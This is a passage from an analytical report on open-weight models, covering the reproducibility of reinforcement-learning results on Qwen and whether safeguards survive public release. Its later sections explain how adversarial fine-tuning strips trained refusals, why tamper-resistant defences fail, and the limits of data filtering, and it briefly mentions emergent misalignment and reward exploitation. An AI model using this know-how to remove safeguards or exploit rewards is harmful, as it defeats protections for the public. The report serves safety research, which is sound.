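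After identical fine-tuning, the mid-trained model solved 64.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, while the model without mid-training solved 60.7%. Mid-training raised the score on the multilingual version by seven points. It also raised scores when the model had three attempts at each problem, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that it added ability as well as reliability. A 120-billion-parameter model improved less on SWE-bench Verified, from 72.9% to 74.3%.

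In an earlier run with 100 billion tokens, most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from the agent records; without them, it was under one point. The team also found that quick tests of the base model didn't reliably predict how good it would be after fine-tuning, so they had to fine-tune every candidate. Published scores may therefore be an unreliable way to choose between base models.

Nvidia's release of these models matters mostly for the research others build on them. The 30-billion-parameter run needed at least 6,000 H100-hours by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, and probably much more in practice. A well-funded university group could attempt a shortened version, but few such groups could pretrain the model that the run starts from.

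### Dependence on Qwen

Qwen's 69% share of new modified models, by Lambert and Brand's count, includes models made by hobbyists and companies as well as researchers. The studies above are a small and unrepresentative sample of research, but they suggest that researchers also favor Qwen. Four of the five models that Cai and colleagues trained came from the Qwen family, one of them by way of DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on one Qwen model. Researchers studying emergent misalignment also moved to Qwen as soon as they needed open weights.

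Qwen reached this position because its models were good and came in many sizes. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 with Ettinger and colleagues, wrote in November 2025 that there were hardly any competing models of around 32 billion parameters outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama 3 came with 8 or 70 billion parameters and nothing in between. Qwen was never the only possible starting point, though, as *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) presented a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model that Nvidia had cut down from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

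A company can still prevent some research by withholding a model. Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen3 32B, so researchers can't repeat on it the comparison that Yue and colleagues made, which requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Alibaba has also withheld the weights of its largest model. If it withholds base models at other sizes, that will first hinder research on how reasoning develops.

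American politicians worry about the same dependence for other reasons. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They accepted that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, but called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

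A ban on contract work could affect university laboratories that hold federal contracts, even though an experiment on an isolated server poses little of the risk that the chairs described. Their other recommendation would do more for researchers. Alibaba or Beijing could stop the release of successors to Qwen2.5, though neither can take the model away from people who already use it. Researchers therefore need good base models from other suppliers, and Olmo 3 32B and Nvidia's Nemotron models already give them some choice.

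### What would have happened anyway

Some of the research that used these models would clearly have happened without their release. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Nvidia could have worked out its mid-training recipe in private. If Alibaba had published nothing, many groups would have used Llama or Mistral models, as plenty did before Qwen became popular.

The substitutes would have been worse for some purposes. DeepSeek's early failures suggest that a weak base model can make reinforcement learning look useless, so researchers limited to weaker models might have given up on methods that work. If nobody had published capable weights, the dispute over RLVR would have stayed inside a few companies, each with its own unpublished results, and outsiders would have seen test scores rise without being able to find out why. Searching for the cause of emergent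 misalignment would have required a company to do the work itself or give outsiders unusually deep access.

Researchers benefited mostly from having some good base model of about the right size, and much less from any one developer's decision to publish. The benefit of a new release, like its risk, should be judged only by what it adds to the models already available. Another fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters adds little for researchers who already have several, while a strong base model from a new supplier adds much more, particularly at a size where Alibaba has stopped publishing its own.

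## Whether results on these models can be reproduced and generalised

Many claims about RLVR rest on a model scoring higher on a mathematics test after training. Another group may be unable to repeat the run, or may find that the gain disappears when they change the random seed, the prompt or the hardware. A gain that is reliable on Qwen may not appear on Llama or Olmo. Even a result that holds for every mid-sized model may not hold for the frontier models that safety researchers most want to understand. Outsiders can check most of this with open weights, but only up to the size of the largest published models.

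### Closed models as objects of study

According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, closed models are unsuitable for most research that aims at general conclusions about language models. One reason is that the provider can change the model at any time. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, for example, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Nobody can repeat that comparison on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions.

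A more recent case is o4-mini, the closed reasoning model that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. OpenAI launched it in April 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. On 22 April, OpenAI gave notice in *Deprecations* that API access would end on 23 October, and by November it no longer listed o4-mini among the models awaiting shutdown. Anyone can still test gpt-oss-120b, but outsiders can't compare it with o4-mini unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases.

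Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, a well-known safety result, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. It plans to shut down the remaining text versions of GPT-4o eight days later. Outsiders will then be unable to repeat the original experiment, though they can still repeat the versions on Qwen.

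A closed product contains more than a language model. Its answers may depend on a hidden system prompt, a content filter, web search or an undisclosed method of picking tokens, and an outsider can't tell which of them caused a particular behaviour. With the weights, a researcher can run the model without any of these.

Closed models are still good enough for some purposes. One success shows that a task is possible, and a proof that others can check is good evidence whatever produced it. Researchers who study how chatbots affect people should usually test the products that people use. However, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) recommends that social scientists start with small, open models, mainly so that others can replicate the findings. It puts less weight on benchmark scores and recommends that researchers validate the whole procedure on their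 own task.

### What counts as repeating a run

A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same prompt. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, and even a model that always picks the most likely token can give different answers on different machines, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

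*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact replay, in which a rerun produces the same text, from distributional reproducibility, in which new samples give statistically similar results. Similar results are enough for most research, but exact replay matters more when someone wants to investigate a particular answer.

Hariri and colleagues also want researchers to treat the whole procedure for getting an answer as what they are testing. This includes the prompt, the method of picking tokens, the length limit and any voting between answers. An AIME score for gpt-oss-120b, for example, means little if a paper leaves out the reasoning setting, which can change the score by nearly 40 points.

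Papers that sample many answers per problem need to be especially clear about how they score them. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. With 64 attempts, it almost certainly gets the right answer at least once, but if the software submits the most common answer, it will be wrong about 97% of the time. If a paper reported only "accuracy with 64 samples", the figure for this problem could be nearly 100% or about 3%. Hariri and colleagues published 1.4 million sampled attempts, which other researchers can use to compare scoring methods on identical answers.

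### Thirty questions

Many reasoning papers rely on the AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model gets half of them right in a single run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%. The two extra problems that s1 solved when the team inserted "Wait" are worth 6.7 points, which is too little to be sure of from this test alone.

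Running the test many times removes only part of the error in a model's score. Suppose the test has 30 problems, and the model always solves ten, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and averaging ten runs cuts that to 1.7. But a different set of 30 problems might contain more or fewer that the model can solve. This adds an error of 7.5 points, which repeating the test doesn't reduce. Ten runs therefore reduce the total standard error from 9.1 points to 7.6, and a thousand runs would reduce it only to 7.5.

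Repeated sampling therefore gives an accurate score for those 30 problems, but researchers need more problems to find out how the model would do on others. Comparisons between two models are more reliable, unless one was trained on the test problems, because both are tested on the same ones. Repeated testing also can't show whether a second training run would produce an equally good model, and reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters is too expensive for most university groups to do twice.

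Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how evaluation conditions affect the scores of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's score differed by as much as 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. The team recommends running small tests at least ten times and publishing the code, prompts and outputs.

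They then retested other groups' models under one set of conditions. The three Open-RS models, trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME and the Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, a difference well within the noise. Of the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR improved convincingly on both the 2024 AIME (to 37.0%) and the 2025 AIME (from 22.3% to 30.3%).

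Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned to reason from R1. Three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The same methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME by up to 10 points but barely changed its score on the 2025 AIME, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. Fine-tuning on written solutions generalised better to the newer test. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model made this way, beat the Qwen model it started from by about 18 points on both years' problems.

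The team didn't retest mid-sized models, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning fails on them. Stronger models also have less noisy scores. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 30 problems falls to about 4 points, but accuracy that high leaves hardly any room for a better method to show an improvement.

### Rewarding wrong answers

Even a large, reproducible gain may have little to do with the reward researchers credit for it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual reward for correct answers and with several much worse ones. One rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution, another rewarded attempts at random, and a third rewarded any answer inside the box that the prompt asked for, whether or not it was right.

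| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The figures differ between versions of the study. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, who worked on the study, had reported MATH-500 gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

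Other model families behaved differently. OLMo 2, an earlier model from Ai2, improved substantially only with correct rewards and stayed roughly flat with spurious ones. Llama models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did improve with incorrect rewards, which suggests that something in Qwen's pretraining was responsible.

In theory, random rewards should cancel out. The training software scores each attempt against its group, so random rewards make any kind of answer less likely as often as they make it more likely. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20%. Once the probability has risen by more than that, only changes that lower it take effect, and once it has fallen by more than that, only changes that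 raise it do. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so it never reaches the point where only decreases take effect. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in more than 90% afterwards, even though it couldn't run the code. This habit helped, since 61% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28% of those without. Making every answer start with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

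One version of OLMo 2 had the opposite problem. It wrote code in 98% of its answers and did worse on those than on the rest. Rewarding boxed answers made this model worse, but rewarding boxed answers without code raised its score by 8.9 points. With both models, the reward helped by favouring the better of two habits the model already had.

### Questions the model had seen

Contamination is a simpler explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of questions published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any question correctly.

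The signs of contamination varied between tests. The Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 AIME questions, but none of the 2025 questions and only 0.4% of those in Minerva. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3. They don't know how the questions got into the training data, but public code repositories often contain benchmark problems with their solutions.

So that every problem would be new, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one because exact matches were too rare. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Giving better answers lower rewards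 quickly ruined the model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorized. They reject the alternative that Qwen benefits because it is good at mathematics. If that were so, they argue, it should also have improved on the new problems. But long arithmetic is hard for this model, so the experiment changed the difficulty as well as removing the contamination. Random rewards may simply fail on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

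Part of the apparent gain may also come from underestimating the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the untrained model that were far too low. *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues, who included Prabhu, measured 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. This correction is rough because the two teams used different prompts and settings, but it suggests that much of what the model learned in training was to answer in the expected format.

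### The dispute over the cause

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping or contamination explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at most about a seventeenth the size of the main training signal. They found that random rewards often improved the model without clipping and sometimes made it worse with clipping. Shao and colleagues had found that the gain depended on clipping, and that performance without it rose or fell by chance. The two teams therefore report different results from training the same model in much the same way.

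Chen and colleagues also reported gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though the run later collapsed without clipping. QwQ-32B, the only mid-sized model in the dispute, improved early in training on past AIME problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was probably contaminated didn't show similar gains.

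This is good evidence that the effect isn't unique to one model, but it doesn't rule out contamination. QwQ also comes from Alibaba, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which is short for a distilled reasoning model, so some of the gain could come from learning to finish within that limit.

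Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, an accurate reward gives the correct attempts a combined push of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

before the software adjusts the scale. With 16 attempts, the push is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model has less to lose when a coin toss replaces the right reward. But by the same calculation, the average loss equals the whole push. Random rewards then give correct answers no advantage on average, so the model explains why strong models are more stable under random rewards better than it explains why they improve.

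More recent papers haven't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the view that such rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that in experiments on OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards and random-token prompts, adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome. It proposes that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that a model can already produce from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, considers the cause an open question, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

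The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with the test questions in its pretraining data and one without, and then give both random rewards during reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this with Qwen, but researchers could do it with Olmo 3, at least for the later stages of training, because Ai2 published the data.

### What Qwen-only papers can still show

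A paper that tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5 provides much weaker evidence than its score suggests. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that trained on a single example and one that trained on the model's own most common answers. Both worked well on Qwen but often failed on other model families. A comparison with random rewards would show how much of a gain comes from training regardless of the reward, and a test released after the model would show whether memorized answers matter. These checks take little compute compared with training. Testing a second model family takes more, but it is the only way to find out whether the method depends on traits specific to Qwen.

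Contamination also complicates the dispute over whether RLVR adds ability. If a base model has memorized some answers, it may produce them once in hundreds of attempts, which would make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is. This could have affected Yue and colleagues' results on the 2024 AIME. Their result on Minerva is less likely to be affected because Wu and colleagues found little contamination on that test, though Wu and colleagues checked only smaller Qwen models.

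Other research on Qwen is less affected by whether the model has already seen the questions. This doesn't matter when counting how often a model writes "wait", or how often a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice. Such findings can still be specific to one model family. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to exploit flaws in its reward, even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A safety team that studied only one of these families would get the wrong idea about the other.

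### From mid-sized models to the frontier

Several findings have held across a wide range of model sizes. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up with their trained versions at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Few other results here have evidence from both a leading closed model and very small open ones.

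The strength of an effect varies much more with model size. Nvidia's extra mid-training helped its 30-billion-parameter model more than its 120-billion-parameter one. In *The Invisible Leash?*, the smallest model lost the ability to solve far more questions after reinforcement learning than the larger ones did. Random rewards helped a larger Qwen model a great deal but made little difference to the smallest ones.

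Some conclusions from small models are wrong for larger ones. For example, DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with smaller models failed, but it later worked on a 32-billion-parameter model. A failure at one size is therefore weak evidence about larger models, especially when the method needs the model to sometimes succeed before training can start.

Frontier models also differ from mid-sized ones in more than size. Shao and colleagues suggested that RLVR brings out existing abilities, but they limited this claim to the amounts of compute used in open research. A company that uses far more compute for reinforcement learning could get a different result, and published experiments on mid-sized models can't rule that out. Those experiments also don't show how much of a frontier model's reasoning is visible. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier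 models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Thought Anchors* and similar studies trace how written sentences affect the answer in a 14-billion-parameter model, so they may miss a growing part of what frontier models do.

Researchers can better judge whether a finding generalises to larger models by testing it at several sizes within one family and then on a much larger open model. DeepSeek-R1 is about twenty times the size of a 32-billion-parameter model, and the leading open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points to free services in the United States and Europe that give researchers remote access to the internal states of widely used open models. These services are most useful for measuring activations, but retraining a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would still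 be too expensive for most universities.

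## Whether safeguards survive once the weights are public

A company that offers a model through an API can use separate programs to check what users send and what the model writes back, have staff look for signs of misuse, and close accounts. All of this happens on the company's servers, and none of it is in the weights. Some developers publish filter programs alongside their open models, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard, and these are useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot. But as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch these programs off.

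After a release, a developer can rely only on safeguards inside the model, such as trained refusals or the filtering of its training data.

### Trained refusals

Refusal training changes which answers a model tends to give but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can therefore retrain the model to stop refusing, using a tiny fraction of the computation it took to train the model originally. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training has consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. Even an attack that needed thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

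In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. They gave each model a harm score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. They then looked for the highest harm score at which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but give useless answers. Without the condition, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

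All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74. In preliminary tests on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93. Mid-sized models therefore seem no harder to modify than small ones. The score mostly measures compliance, though. A convincing answer may still be wrong, and the tasks a model without refusals can help with depend on its knowledge.

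Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data raised harm scores too, so a research group that fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose may publish a less safe one. Others remove the refusals on purpose. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified to have no safeguards.

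### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. The usual idea is to simulate attacks during training and to judge the model by how it behaves after each one. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimize

$$L_{\text{ability}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

The first term is the model's error on ordinary tasks. In the second, *a* is a simulated attack, *a*(*θ*) is the set of weights that the attack produces, and the loss is high if a model with those weights gives harmful help. The developer averages this loss over many attacks and uses *λ* to set how much the average counts. A model whose refusals would disappear after a few steps of retraining would do badly under this formula, but it can do very well under ordinary refusal training, which measures harm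 at *θ* itself.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, the best-known method of this kind, as the first to withstand the paper's demanding tests. TAR did much worse in tests by two independent groups, which found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues then tested a Llama model that TAR's developers had published. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. Only 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

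Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of random guessing, and average harm scores were still at least 0.70. Some defences did work against a deliberately weakened attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With careful tuning, one of them lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might be useful against accidents, for example when a business fine-tunes on data that contains a few bad examples.

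Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests by others, the best defence withstands only several hundred steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks. The defences probably fail partly because developers train against a narrow set of simulated attacks, and a real attacker can choose an attack outside that set. The knowledge is also still in the model, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again.

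### "Deep Ignorance"

A developer can avoid that problem by removing dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. To assess safety, they measured the models' knowledge of material that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

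O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. The first looks for words on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged whether they were about the unwanted subject. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training. For the main pretraining text, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list caught, about 8.4% of the total, which also removed plenty of harmless biology. The two main filtered models differed only in how the last 50 billion tokens were filtered. One used the word list alone, and the other used both stages.

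The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, whereas random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model judged each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. Filtering did not measurably reduce their common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

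The filtered models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. That was more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the leading post-training defence but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject.

The 305 million tokens are a small amount of text, about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that training on this much text would cost less than $100 and treat it as enough to recover the lost performance. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable text and the skill needed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the real obstacle,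 because the dataset and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. This is plausible for specialized knowledge that few people have written down, but nobody has measured how good the text needs to be.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

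A model that can find documents by itself is a greater concern than one that reads documents the user already has, since that user may not need a model to read them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical answers better than other people do, so a model with no background in a subject may also search badly. They know of no direct test of this on large models. Such a test matters most for reasoning models, because one that searches as persistently as gpt-oss-120b did for Li and colleagues might make up for a good deal of missing knowledge.

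### Larger models and stronger filters

The *Deep Ignorance* models are smaller than mid-sized, can't hold a conversation and weren't trained to reason. The main public experiments of 2026 used even smaller models, though several compared a range of sizes.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by deleting individual medical words and phrases from the training data. This did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects, such as biology, than deleting whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were deleted. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining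 Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost ability took more computation in larger models, both in total and as a share of the original training, but it cost less than $80 even at 3 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found instead that this share fell as models grew. But Maiwald and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

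In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by also making the model worse at the unwanted subject during pretraining. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model less likely to predict some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, this made medical knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The advantage was only threefold at about 100 million parameters, so the method may become more useful at larger sizes.

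| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Training that restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.1 million tokens |

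The last column varies so much partly because the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one did, which it can achieve partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to questions. "20 times harder" is still very easy, since even the strengthened model met Glarou and Jaggi's standard after less than a minute of training on one H100.

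The only evidence here from a released mid-sized model is discouraging. According to Casper and colleagues, a later study found OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss training data ineffective. That doesn't show that filtering fails at this size, because the method is sensitive to details and developers rarely report in model cards how much text they removed. A fair test would be to train two mid-sized models that differ only in the filter. Based on Ai2's reported cost for Olmo 3, the pretraining alone would cost about $4 million.

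### Which dangers a filter can remove

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. When researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need special knowledge to be insulting or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples can't prevent it. Having seen bad behaviour may even help a model avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

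Cyberattacks are a difficult case for filtering, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Mid-sized reasoning models owe much of their appeal to their skill at programming, and a filter strict enough to prevent attacks might well remove some of that skill. Developers can more easily leave out specialized virology, which most users don't need.

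Other problems on Casper and colleagues' list of 16 affect filtering. Developers don't know how well their filters work in less common languages, or whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless text. They also can't reliably trace a modified model back to the original, because ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can erase watermarks. The most basic question is whether any safeguard in the weights can make misuse difficult enough to matter.

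### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. For six families, it mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. There were one to three sentences on this for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and a full section only for IBM's Granite. Some of these passages were about data for later safety training, which offers less protection against tampering than filtering the pretraining text. None of the documentation mentioned training against tampering or releasing the model in stages for safety, and only gpt-oss's included tests of adversarial fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1's documentation mentioned none of the safeguards Casper and colleagues looked for.

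A developer may do more than it reports, and the survey is more than a year old. The staged release planned for Inkling 2 Small is the kind that was missing in 2025. But the incentives haven't changed much. The developer pays for a safeguard and risks a weaker model, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

### What each defence costs researchers

Tamper-resistant training conflicts directly with the main reason for publishing weights. It cannot distinguish a researcher who wants to study how harmful behaviour develops from an attacker. The studies of emergent misalignment, for example, needed models that harmful training could easily change, so a resistant model would have been useless for them. If the resistance also extended to harmless training, the model would be a poor starting point for RLVR, and its developer would have given up much of the benefit of release for a safeguard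 that determined attackers can still remove.

Filtering does much less damage to research. Someone who studies RLVR on mathematics, counts how often a model writes "wait", or looks for the cause of emergent misalignment doesn't need a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens. Researchers can still retrain the model however they like. Filtering has even created new research material, since O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for others to compare. Anthropic has also pretrained pairs of models with and without harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training text.

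Filtering would prevent some research, however. A researcher would have to put dangerous knowledge back into a filtered model before measuring how much the model's own knowledge would help someone make a biological weapon, or before testing ways to remove such knowledge after training. A broad filter could also hold back work on vaccines and infectious diseases. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models got worse at biology as well as medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues' word list included "pathogen".

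Filtering training data can also make it harder to teach a model to recognize dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained with individual words removed from their data learned this better than unfiltered ones did, but the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A model like this could learn to refuse a whole subject, but researchers couldn't use it to study how to refuse only the dangerous questions within that subject.

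Filtering would have little effect on research into deception, cheating in training and most other bad behaviour, because these depend more on a model's tendencies than on specialized facts. It therefore prevents a fairly narrow set of experiments, which researchers could do under controlled access.

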